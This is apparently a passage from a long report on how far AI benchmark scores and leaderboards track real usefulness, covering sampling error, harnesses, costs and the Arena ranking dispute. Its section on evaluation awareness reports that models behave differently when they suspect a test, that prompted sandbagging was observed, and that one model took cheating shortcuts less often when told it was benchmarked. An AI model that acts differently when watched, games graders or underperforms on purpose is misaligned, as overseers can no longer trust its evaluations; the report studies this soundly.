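*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) measured people's work instead of results on other tests. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did short professional tasks, each with one of 13 models or with none. Experts graded the results out of seven. People took about 8% less time with a model one year newer, which is roughly two minutes saved on a 25-minute task.

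The quality of people's work, however, did not improve with better models. On writing and analysis tasks, Merali also had experts grade what the models produced alone. Those grades rose by about half a point for every tenfold increase in training compute, and the best models averaged more than 6. But people who used the models averaged about 4.35 whichever one they had. They improved the weaker models' drafts and made the stronger models' drafts worse. A grade of 5 doubled their pay, so many people with the best models would have earned more by handing in the model's answer unchanged.

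A benchmark that tests models alone would have shown steady progress in quality, but the quality of the finished work did not improve. Merali compared models by release date and computing power, not by benchmark scores, so the experiment is only indirect evidence on whether scores track usefulness. Participants also used a plain chat window with little access to tools, and on tasks that needed several steps and outside software, the time saved per year of model progress was too small to distinguish from zero. Current agents may give different results.

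Hua's study is a more direct test because it starts from a gap in scores. Fable 5 scored 80.0% on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, and Claude Opus 4.8, which most of the developers used during the suspension, scored 69.2%. With Fable 5 available, the share of pull requests merged within seven days was 1.4 percentage points higher, with an uncertainty range of −1.4 to +4.3. But this measure left little room for a better model to show an improvement, because over 90% of pull requests already succeeded before Fable 5 came out and the developers approved most of their own.

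### A proposal to rank agents by predictive validity

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, June 2026) proposes that leaderboards for AI agents stop ranking by average score. The leaderboards would instead reward agents whose position holds up on tasks outside the leaderboard, because those are the tasks a buyer will give them.

Their evidence comes from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks such as diagnosing a faulty chiller. In a competition with 149 teams, organisers compared the public ranking with a ranking on hidden tasks. For planning, the two rankings agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.69 across 20 teams, although average scores were 11.3 points lower on the hidden tasks. For carrying out the plans, the correlation was −0.13, which would mean the public ranking did not predict the hidden one. But only 13 teams had both results,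 so the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.64 to 0.45.

Patel and colleagues suggest three checks of increasing difficulty:

- Rank agents on part of a benchmark and see whether the order holds on the rest.
- Rank them on some kinds of equipment and test them on another, for example from chillers to hydraulic pumps.
- Reword the tasks, rename the machines or add irrelevant details, none of which should trouble an agent that understands the job.

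An agent's new score would then be

PV = α × (average score) − β × (variation in its rank across the checks) − γ × (spread of its scores across tasks)

A steady agent could outrank an erratic one with a higher average. How often this happens depends on the weights α, β and γ, which Patel and colleagues have not set. An operator who can easily catch failures may prefer the erratic agent, so no single set of weights will suit every buyer.

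They have not run the experiment either, but they say what would count against them. They predict, for example, that the correlation between public and outside rankings would fall below 0.85 on at least two of the three checks. All their evidence comes from industrial maintenance, and much of it from unpublished reports, several of them student projects. They also have no data linking any ranking to results in a working plant, such as how often operators overrule the agent or how many faults it prevents. Their "predictive validity" therefore covers only how well rankings on one set of test tasks predict rankings on another, not how well they predict usefulness.

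### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. The economist Charles Goodhart made the point about monetary policy in 1975. In AI, the pressure to target benchmark scores comes from buyers and the press. High scores win customers, so developers train their models to do well on the tests that customers watch. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, writes that developers know much more clearly how to raise scores than how to create meaningful benchmarks.

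Developers can respond to this pressure without cheating. Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026) gives the example of SWE-bench, where a model receives a bug report and a copy of a public project and must write a fix that passes the project's tests. Developers can train a model on thousands of similar exercises. The model will learn something about fixing software, but also habits that help mainly in this format, such as using the existing tests to work out what the fix should do. A company that wants a new feature built on its private code will benefit from the general skill but get little from the habits, so the score rises faster than the ability. The article gives no data on the size of this effect.

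*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) examines the effect of training models on the kind of task a test uses, as distinct from contamination with the test questions themselves. The researchers gave every model the same extra training on the relevant kind of task before testing it. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, newer models had seemed better than older ones of similar scale. After the extra training, old and new models followed the same curve, according to a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Much of the newer models' lead had come from better preparation for the test.

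Whether training for the format harms order, level or trend depends on who does it. In the earlier example, three models score 60%, 70% and 80%. If all three developers do it and gain ten points each, the order stays correct and only the level becomes less accurate. If only the weakest model's developer does it and gains 25 points, that model leads with 85% while still completing the fewest jobs. If each generation of models gets more of this training than the last, scores will overstate how fast models are improving.

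### Hardt's defence of rankings

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who co-wrote the work on test-task training, accepts most criticisms of benchmarks. In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he agrees that they invite gaming and give a distorted picture of what models can do. But he argues that they drove real progress for decades because the rankings were right even when the scores were not.

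His main example is ImageNet. Researchers competed on its public test images for years, which should have made the test unreliable. In 2019, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new images in the same way as the originals and tested the models on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models stayed largely the same, and models that had gained on the old images had gained at least as much on the new ones. Patel and colleagues cite this study as evidence that ranks fall when the data change, but it mainly found a drop in accuracy.

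Researchers later built ImageNot, a set of noisy pictures from the web that resembled ImageNet only in size. When they trained the best-known model designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Hardt therefore argues that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks, and that the scores themselves don't carry over from one dataset to another.

In these comparisons, every design learned from the same training images, so a better result pointed to a better design. Developers of language models, by contrast, choose their own training data and rarely disclose it in full. A high score may mean that a model is more capable or that it was trained more for the test, and the ranking alone is not enough to tell which. Hardt compares this to choosing between a better student and a worse one who crammed for the exam.

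When a ranking combines many tasks, adding weak models can change the order at the top. Suppose a table ranks models by their total wins against rivals across three tasks. Model A beats model B on two tasks and loses on the third, so A leads by two wins to one. Then two weak models join. Both lose to A and B on the first two tasks, but on the third they beat A and lose to B. A now has six wins and B has seven, so B takes first place although neither A nor B has changed. An index that averages raw scores avoids this problem, but its order still depends on the weight of each task.

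Hardt's remaining worry is that as models overtake the people who mark their answers, benchmark makers turn to AI judges, which tend to favour their own answers. Statistical corrections need some reliable human marks. When the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human marks would.

Different benchmarks still rank language models somewhat similarly. In Zhu's data, the average correlation between two benchmarks' rankings was 0.79, though part of that agreement comes from newer models beating older ones on every benchmark. Patel and colleagues cite a comparison of six agent benchmarks in which the correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. At the lower end, two buyers relying on different benchmarks would often choose different models.

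Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, propose giving each model the same practice training before each test. When they did this, rankings from different tests that had contradicted each other largely agreed. The method requires permission to train the model, which developers of closed models often don't give. It also measures what a model could achieve after further training, while most buyers use models as they come. Those buyers benefit from a model's existing preparation if it covers the work they need done. Zhang and colleagues still recommend ordinary testing for judging whether a model is ready to use.

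## When is a lead on a leaderboard a real difference between models?

A lead is a real difference if it would reappear on a new set of similar tasks. A benchmark holds only a few of the tasks its makers could have written, so one model may lead because the chosen tasks happened to suit it. The lead may also come from the harness, the reasoning setting or luck in a single run. Readers can estimate the effect of chance with simple arithmetic, but measuring the effect of the harness requires testing the same model in more than one.

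### Sampling error

Suppose a model solves 400 of 500 tasks, a score of 80%. If the tasks are independent draws from a large pool of similar ones, the standard error (the typical distance between the score and the model's true success rate on the whole pool) is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 500) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points

About 95% of scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. A score of 80% with a standard error of about 1.8 points therefore has a margin of 3.5 points, which gives a 95% interval of 76.5% to 83.5%. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks. Version 5 of the Intelligence Index has 40 physics problems, and the margin on that many tasks would be about 12 points at the same score. Ratings based on human votes also have a sampling error, which depends on the number of votes.

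Checking whether two models' confidence intervals overlap is a poor way to compare them, because it ignores that both models attempted the same tasks. Only the tasks that one model solved and the other failed help show which is better.

Suppose models A and B disagree on 40 of the 500 tasks. A alone solves 25 of these and B alone solves 15, so A leads by 10 tasks, or 2 points. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the test is

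z = (25 − 15) / √(25 + 15) ≈ 1.6

A's lead falls short of the usual threshold of 1.96, which equally good models would pass only about 5% of the time. An exact calculation gives a 15% chance of a split at least this uneven between equal models. To pass the threshold with 40 disagreements, A would need to win 27 to 13, a lead of 2.8 points.

A 2-point lead is stronger evidence of a real difference when the models disagreed on fewer tasks. If they disagreed on 12 tasks and A won 11 of them, z would be 2.9, but if they disagreed on 100 and A won 55, z would be 1.0. Readers can't tell these cases apart from the two totals alone.

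Sometimes the totals are so close that no pattern of results could separate the models. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a leaderboard from an evaluation company, had Claude Opus 5 first on 1 September with 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro second with 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol third with 96.2%, all in the same harness. On 500 tasks, those scores mean 485, 482 and 481 successes. At best for Claude Opus 5, it solved every task DeepSeek V4 Pro solved and three more. But if two equally good models disagreed on three tasks, one of them would win all three a quarter of the time. If they disagreed on four, as in Claude Opus 5's best case against GPT-5.6 Sol, one would win all four an eighth of the time.

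Long leaderboards make false differences more likely. Twenty models form 190 pairs, and if all twenty were equally good, nine or ten pairs would pass the 5% significance threshold on average.

A lead that falls below the threshold is still weak evidence that the leader is better. A buyer choosing between two models at the same price should pick the leader. The threshold matters more to someone who would have to pay extra for the leader or rebuild a product around it.

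### Why more tasks may not help

The formula for sampling error assumes that tasks are independent. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 open-source Python projects, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, and a model that knows one project's code will probably do well on many of its tasks. If each project supplied the same number of tasks, and results within a project had a correlation of only 0.05, the 500 tasks would provide as much information as about 165 independent ones. The margin of error would be about 6 points instead of 3.5. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of tasks from those 12 projects would provide no more information than 240 independent ones.

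Results also vary between runs. A model that always solves 350 of the 500 tasks, always fails 50, and has an even chance on each of the other 100 would average 80%, but two of its runs would differ by at least 2 points about 18% of the time. Averaging several runs reduces this variation, but the average doesn't show whether the model solves a given task on every attempt or only on some.

Repeating runs is expensive. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, gives costs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public comparison of agents on nine benchmarks. One run on HAL's 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified cost a median of $163 and as much as $1,600. HAL ran most combinations of model and harness only once.

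Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, used HAL's results to ask which rankings would survive a change of tasks or harness. They had 29,923 attempts at tasks by 54 models in 13 harnesses, and counted one model at two reasoning settings as two models. Their method, generalizability theory, comes from psychological and educational testing. It splits the variation in results into parts and estimates how much of it reflects lasting differences between models. In simplified notation, the reliability of a ranking of models is

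R = M / (M + T/t + H/h + E/(t × h))

M is the variation due to lasting differences between models. T is the variation that arises because some models suit particular tasks, and H is the equivalent for harnesses. E is the remaining variation. The benchmark has t tasks, and each model attempts them in h harnesses. A reliability of 1 means the ranking contains no error from these sources.

Adding tasks shrinks T/t and E/(t × h) but doesn't change H/h. If M = 1, T = 2, H = 1 and E = 3, running 50 tasks in each of two harnesses gives a reliability of 0.64, and an unlimited number of tasks would raise it only to 0.67. Running 25 tasks in each of four harnesses, which is also 100 attempts per model, would raise it to 0.74.

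When Hardy, Azam and colleagues treated each pairing of a model and a harness as one product, reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 across nine benchmarks. When they tried to rank the models regardless of harness, it ranged from 0.148 to 0.841, and unlimited tasks would have raised it by at most about 0.10. The lowest figure came from Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark that already has 300 tasks. Unlimited tasks would have raised its reliability only to 0.153.

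A company that buys a finished coding agent can therefore rely more on such a ranking than a company that takes the model and builds its own harness. High reliability means only that the order would hold on similar tasks. The researchers also found that the scores were much less reliable than the rankings on every benchmark, so the data are better evidence of which system ranks higher than of how well each one performs.

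Using several kinds of benchmark made rankings of models more reliable than lengthening one benchmark did. For the same number of tasks, the projected reliability of a ranking rose from about 0.44 on one benchmark to 0.75 across nine. The full set of tests cost more than $47,000, while about 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 for $8,144.

The researchers then compared their estimates of the models' ability with four benchmarks they had left out. On average, the estimates put about 89% of pairs of models in the same order as those benchmarks, compared with 73% for a simple average of HAL scores. Three of the four comparisons involved only six or seven models, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The harness estimates are also rough, because each HAL benchmark used only two or three harnesses. For Online-Mind2Web, the agreement between two harnesses' rankings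 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.004 to 0.577, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

Ndzomga tested whether agents can be ranked using fewer tasks. A task that nearly every agent solves, or nearly every agent fails, does little to separate them, so Ndzomga kept only those that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. When the agents under test used a harness that was absent from the earlier data, the best way of choosing tasks still put about 90% of pairs of agents in the same order as the full benchmark. But predictions of the agents' scores got worse, and the share of variation they explained fell from 90% to 65%.

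Ndzomga compared a short test with a full one for the same agents, each a fixed pairing of model and harness, and found that the short test can reproduce a leaderboard's order. This does not show that a model would keep its place in another harness, which is where Hardy, Azam and colleagues found the largest errors.

Sadeghi and colleagues write that rank alone fails to capture broader capability. They base this on earlier studies, including one by Alzahrani and colleagues in which small changes to a test, such as reordering the answer options, moved models substantially up or down the ranking. The interviews Sadeghi and colleagues conducted did not compare ranks with any measure of capability, so they add no new evidence on this point.

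### How the harness and settings change a score

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, tested the same three OpenAI models in two harnesses on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. Terminus-2 gives a model only a command line, while Codex CLI is OpenAI's own coding agent. All three models used their highest reasoning setting. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* gives these results:

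| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex CLI | Score reported by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |

Switching from Terminus-2 to Codex CLI added 4 points to the largest model's score, 12 to mini's and 15 to nano's. A buyer who saw only the Terminus-2 results would see the largest model lead mini by 12 points, but in Codex CLI it led by 4. Mini and nano also changed places. Chance could explain that swap, because they were within 1.5 points of each other both times, but it is a much less likely explanation for gains of 12 and 15 points.

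CAIS was trying to reproduce OpenAI's figures, but its Codex CLI scores for the two larger models were 3 to 4 points lower. So two tests that use a harness of the same name can give different results. Differences in hardware, time limits or the handling of faulty tasks may explain some of the gap.

On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI changed its harness for SWE-bench Verified, upgraded the test environments and raised the token limits. It then retested the most important models. Scores improved "significantly", but Epoch does not say by how much. Because Epoch made all three changes together, the harness may account for only part of the gain. Epoch's main chart now leaves out the older results.

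The current version shows how many small choices go into a harness. After each step, the model receives a reminder of how many tokens it has left. It can use a command line and two editing tools, one in Anthropic's style and one in OpenAI's. Epoch chose these tools because other developers often adopt them, but models trained with different tools may do worse with them. The prompt also includes an instruction not to change the tests. Without it, a model might sensibly rename part of the program, update the tests to match, and fail because the grader runs the original tests.

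Some choices, such as leaving out a few tasks, matter much less. Epoch leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they do not run reliably on its machines. Developers have made similar cuts. OpenAI, for example, tested GPT-5 on 477 tasks. Epoch calculated that leaving out its 16 tasks would change GPT-5 Mini's score on another SWE-bench leaderboard by 0.1 points.

A benchmark with a time limit can mark correct answers wrong. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed its grading of SciCode, a test of scientific programming, so that slow but correct code would no longer count as a failure. Whether the old rule was a fault depends on how the code will be used. A researcher who runs an analysis once may not mind the wait, but someone who runs the same code every minute will.

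More reasoning usually raises a score, as it did for Claude Opus 5.5 on the Intelligence Index, but not always. On GDP.pdf, the test of long professional documents, Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 33.4% at its "high" setting and 28.0% at the more expensive "xhigh" setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). GDP.pdf has only 100 tasks, so the drop may be due to chance. Still, a buyer with this kind of work has no reason to pay for the higher setting without trying both.

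### Cost as part of the result

Models with similar scores can cost very different amounts to run. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Neon scored 59 on Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index, roughly level with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, which both scored 58. Each model ran in its own developer's harness.

| Model and harness | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon in Antigravity CLI | 59 | $6.86 |
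| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 58 | $12.61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 in Claude Code | 58 | $15.47 |

The one-point lead is too small to matter, but Neon cost less than half as much as Fable 5.2. A ranking based only on scores would leave out this cost difference, the most useful fact in the table. Seven of the eight researchers Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed wanted leaderboards to show costs, more than asked for any other missing feature.

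A more expensive model can still be the better buy if failures are costly. Fable 5.2 costs $8.61 more per task than Neon. If it succeeded on five more of every hundred of a company's own tasks, the company would pay an extra $861 to avoid five failures, or about $172 each. That would be worth paying if an engineer needed half a day to repair each failure, but not if the repair took ten minutes.

Published costs need as much care as scores. Artificial Analysis (2026) divides the total cost of running its Intelligence Index by the number of tasks. This averages short questions with long projects, so a buyer with only short questions would pay far less per task. The average also depends on which prices are used. Artificial Analysis put Neon at $6.44 per task and its predecessor, Gemini 4 Carbon, at $7.76, based on Carbon's standard price. But Google was selling Carbon at half price until 30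 November, and at that price it would have cost about $3.88 per task, less than Neon. Neon was faster, at about 21 minutes per task against Carbon's 36.

Comparing scores from different months can also mislead. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 a coding-agent score of 62 and Gemini 4 Carbon 59. Its November article gave them 58 and 55, without explaining the change. Since both fell by four points, a change in the test is more likely than a change in both models. Someone who compared Carbon's October score with Neon's November score would see 59 for both and conclude that Google had made no progress, but the November scores put Neon about three points ahead of Carbon.

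### Models that suspect they are being tested

A score can also mislead if a model behaves differently during a test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening. A related concern is that models may suspect they are being tested. The evidence on this comes mostly from alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A model that recognises such a test can choose to behave well.

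cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's audit of its model Claude Mythos 5.2. Investigators examined the model's internal workings, and an automated judge looked for cases in which it treated the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice. The judge found this in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

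OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) tried to measure the effect directly in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They gave agents long tasks that included a warning, restriction or obstacle, and compared the agents' decisions with similar ones in real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation changed the results substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the opposite direction when it was incorrect. A model's guess about the purpose of a test may therefore affect its results more than its suspicion that it is being tested.

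A model cannot solve a problem on a capability test merely by noticing that it is being tested, and its suspicion could lower its score only if it held back. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), the law firm CMS's summary of an earlier AISI report, says that models could sometimes underperform when prompted to, but that AISI had not yet found them doing so spontaneously.

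A model's suspicion that it is being tested could also change its score by changing how it does the task. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 in a programming environment designed to encourage cheating. The model took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt said the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Claude Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. If a grader rewards shortcuts, a model that avoids them during tests would score lower than an equally capable model that takes them. peralice did the work in a couple of days, used one environment for this comparison, and calls the results very tentative.

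To check whether signs of a test affect a model's capability scores, an evaluator could give it the same tasks twice, once in a form that resembles a benchmark and once as ordinary work. The paired calculation applies here too. If the outcome changed on 40 of 500 tasks, at least 27 of those changes would have to go in the same direction to pass the usual threshold for statistical significance. The effect would distort the order of two models only if it were larger for one than the other.

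## Can rankings based on human votes be trusted?

Rankings based on human votes are fairly good evidence of which answers people prefer when the gap between two models is large. They are much less reliable for the top few places, where models are often almost tied, and a vote doesn't show whether an answer was correct. The best-known such ranking is Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. In 2025 they formed a company, Arena Intelligence Inc., under the brand name LMArena, according to McKay's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*. The brand became Arena on 28 January 2026, according to *Arena (AI platform)* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

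Arena has a financial reason to please the developers it ranks, although it presents itself as a neutral third party. Its revenue comes from paid evaluations, according to Constantin (2026) in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. Annualised revenue grew from $30 million in January 2026 to $100 million in June, and in October Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026).

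### From votes to ratings

A visitor to Arena types a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models. The visitor can vote for either answer, call a tie or mark both as bad. Arena shows the models' names only after the vote, and it discards votes from conversations in which a model revealed its identity. Arena says visitors had cast more than 82 million votes by mid-2026.

Ranking models by the share of votes they win would favour those that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each model one rating, R, and chooses the ratings that best fit all the votes. The chance that model A beats model B is

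P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

| Lead in points | Expected win rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 53% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

Arena counts a tie as half a win for each side, so these win rates include half the ties. If 35 of every 100 votes are ties, a model with a 20-point lead would win about 35 votes and lose about 30. Someone who switched to the higher-rated model would prefer its answer slightly more often than the old model's, and would often see no difference.

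Arena ratings are evidence of how models rank against each other, but not of how useful any of them is in absolute terms. The ratings have no natural zero, so Arena fixes the scale by giving one old model, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, a rating of 1,114. A model rated 1,500 should win 64% of its votes against one rated 1,400, whether both usually solve the visitor's problem or both usually fail.

Rankings based on human votes are also imperfect evidence of trends over time. Visitors' prompts change, and a model that Arena has retired keeps the rating it earned on older prompts. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A retired model that was good at Russian would have gained from that change if it had stayed on the leaderboard.

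Giving each model a single rating also misstates some head-to-head results. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues analysed 1.8 million Arena votes in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) and found that contests between closely related models were more one-sided than the ratings predicted. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the 7,797 votes between them that were not ties, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. This is probably because similar answers differ in only a few details, so the better one wins more consistently, whereas a choice between very different answers depends more on taste.

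This matters most to people deciding whether to upgrade to a new version of a model. Versions of the same model also tie more often than unrelated models do (44% of votes against 35%), so a new version may be clearly better on some prompts and indistinguishable on many others. The order of the leaderboard barely changed when Bakshi and colleagues corrected for the effect.

### The dispute over private testing

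*The Leaderboard Illusion* is the most detailed critique of how Arena is run. It draws on two million votes and covers 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Many of its authors work at Cohere, which develops models and had entered several in Arena. They say they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in unusually few contests.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" mainly argues that a few large companies could test many unreleased models privately on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best result. To count these models, the researchers visited the arena about 150 times a day from January to March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. They identified 64 private models from ten organisations. Meta had 27 on the main leaderboard in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, Google had 10 and Amazon had 7. The counts are approximate because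 models can misidentify their maker, but most of the Meta models repeatedly identified themselves as Llama.

The researchers also found that some developers' models appeared in contests far more often than others. The most frequently shown models from OpenAI and Google each appeared in 34% of the contests sampled on one day, compared with 3.3% for the startup Reka. These are peaks from small samples. OpenAI's figure came from 100 contests on the day after it released GPT-4.5, and Arena shows new models more often so that their ratings settle quickly.

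Arena had also stopped, or nearly stopped, showing 205 of the 243 public models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. This affected 80% of proprietary models and 88–89% of open ones. The lack of notice is a more serious fault than the difference in rates, because readers could not tell which ratings were still current.

The more often a developer's models appear in Arena, the more data the developer gets from it. Some of that data is directly reusable, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. To test whether such data could help a developer prepare for Arena, researchers trained three versions of a small model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples taken from Arena. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, the versions won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B. Their scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge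 test, did not improve, so the training showed no sign of a gain beyond Arena's kind of question.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that an AI judge, not human voters, marked the ArenaHard answers. The experiment is therefore only indirect evidence about Arena ratings. LMArena also denies favoring large companies. It says that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test as many variants as LMArena had capacity for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine models in early 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI. But it promised to say explicitly in future that every developer may test several variants, which suggests that the earlier policy had not made this clear.

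### Why the best of ten scores too high

Suppose a developer enters ten identical copies of a model and publishes only the highest rating. Each rating is the model's true rating plus a random error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest of ten is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives the standard deviation as about 347/√n points after n votes, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes, the number Arena normally collects before it lists a model. The published rating would then be too high by about

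1.54 × 6.3 ≈ 10 points

For 50 identical copies, the same calculation gives about 14 points. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives 18 in its appendix because it uses an approximation that is too high for numbers this small. LMArena's estimate is 11, so the two sides nearly agree about identical models.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* and LMArena disagree about how much testing several variants raises the best score when the variants really differ. The paper's summary box puts the gain at about 100 points for ten variants, but its main text gives about 50 points for twenty. Both figures come from a simulation, and LMArena complains that the spread between the variants was chosen arbitrarily. The gain does depend on that spread. For the best of ten to gain 100 points, the variants' ratings would need a standard deviation of about 65 points, ten times the random error after 3,000 votes. With a true standard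 deviation of 20 points, the best of ten would gain about 32.

Roughly 29 of those 32 points would reflect a real difference in how much voters like the variants, and only 3 would be luck, which new votes would remove. LMArena is therefore right that the bias shrinks as votes accumulate, and that private testing helps a developer find the variant people like best. A buyer who wants that variant isn't harmed, provided the developer releases it. But a developer that can try ten variants has an advantage over an equally capable one that enters a single model, and it will tend to choose the variant Arena's voters prefer, which may not be the one its customers want.

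The researchers also tried this on the live site. They entered two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a Cohere model, without telling Arena that the copies were the same. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. As LMArena pointed out, the gap was well within chance, since each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points. But the test does show that one model can rank several places above another without being any better. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them, which is a slightly bigger gap than chance would usually produce.

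### The Llama 4 episode

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, a model called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" took second place on the leaderboard. Meta had released a different version of Maverick for download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, Arena's operators said Meta should have made clear that the second-place model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 of the model's contests for public review and added the downloadable version to the arena so that it could get its own rating.

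Developers who picked Llama 4 for its second place would have downloaded a different version from the experimental one that earned the rank. The label was misleading, though the votes may have measured the experimental version's appeal quite accurately. LMArena later wrote that it had always published results only for publicly available models, which is hard to reconcile with its listing of the experimental Maverick.

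Willison was also disappointed by the operators' first reply to *The Leaderboard Illusion*. The operators said they published a score only for the model a developer released, to stop developers from reporting their highest test score. Willison answered that a developer could still test dozens of models, release the one with the highest score and leave the other scores unpublished. Readers could also have used those scores to judge how consistently the developer makes good models.

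LMArena (2025) changed its policy on 27 May. If a developer tests more than ten models at once before a release, LMArena now marks the rating "provisional" until 2,000 new votes have come in. It also promised to keep a public list of retired models and, from July, to share all the votes behind the leaderboard so that others could recalculate it.

It did not adopt the critics' two strongest proposals, which were to publish the score of every variant tested and to limit each developer to perhaps three variants. A developer can still test ten models without any mark. If the ten were identical, the highest-scoring one would start about 10 points too high, and about 6 of those points would remain after 2,000 new votes, assuming the rating pools old and new votes equally.

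### What voters reward

Arena's visitors are self-selected and write their own prompts. Many are developers, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* notes that visitors like puzzles such as counting the letter r in "strawberry". One set of 33,000 conversations had dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer. At the time of the study, Arena also limited prompts to 12,000 characters, roughly 2,000 English words. This ruled out questions about a long contract or a large codebase, so a company that wants help with long documents learns little from these votes.

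The French government runs its own arena, compar:IA, for conversations in French. *compar:IA* (2026) describes its ranking as "indicative rather than definitive" because the results depend on who votes and what they ask.

Voters can also be wrong. Someone who asks a question because they don't know the answer may prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that preference votes favour answers that seem helpful and do much less to enforce accuracy, honesty or safety. However, when Arena's founders compared visitors' votes with experts' judgments of the same kind of contest, the two largely agreed. Most votes are therefore unlikely to be careless, but voters and experts can agree on which of two answers is better even when neither is good enough to use.

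Length and layout affect votes too. Arena tries to correct for this with a method called style control, which includes the differences in length and formatting between two answers in the Bradley–Terry calculation. Suppose models A and B give equally good answers, but A wins 56% of the votes only because its answers are longer. The ordinary ratings would put A about 42 points ahead. Style control removes that lead if it estimates the effect of length correctly.

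The correction can also remove too much. If A's answers are longer because they include a necessary step that B leaves out, some of the 42 points reflect better content. The correction can also only adjust for features that somebody has measured. For example, an answer that praises the visitor's question may win votes without being longer. LMArena has worked on "sentiment control" to separate the effects of tone and emotion from those of helpfulness. It also argues that helping developers tune their models to the preferences of millions of people is "a positive thing". That defence is fair for a product people use for conversation, but weaker for a tool that checks invoices, where the user needs the right total and may never read the rest.

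### How two votes changed the top model

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, found that removing two votes from a set of 57,477 Arena votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview into first place, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. Trying every combination of votes would have taken far too long. To find those two, they estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ratings. In a separate check, removing three votes swapped the models in fifth and sixth place.

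In the two votes that decided first place, GPT-4-1106-preview lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have an unusually large effect. If the formula gives a model a 90% chance of winning and it loses, the loss counts against it almost twice as much as a loss to an equal opponent, where its chance was 50%.

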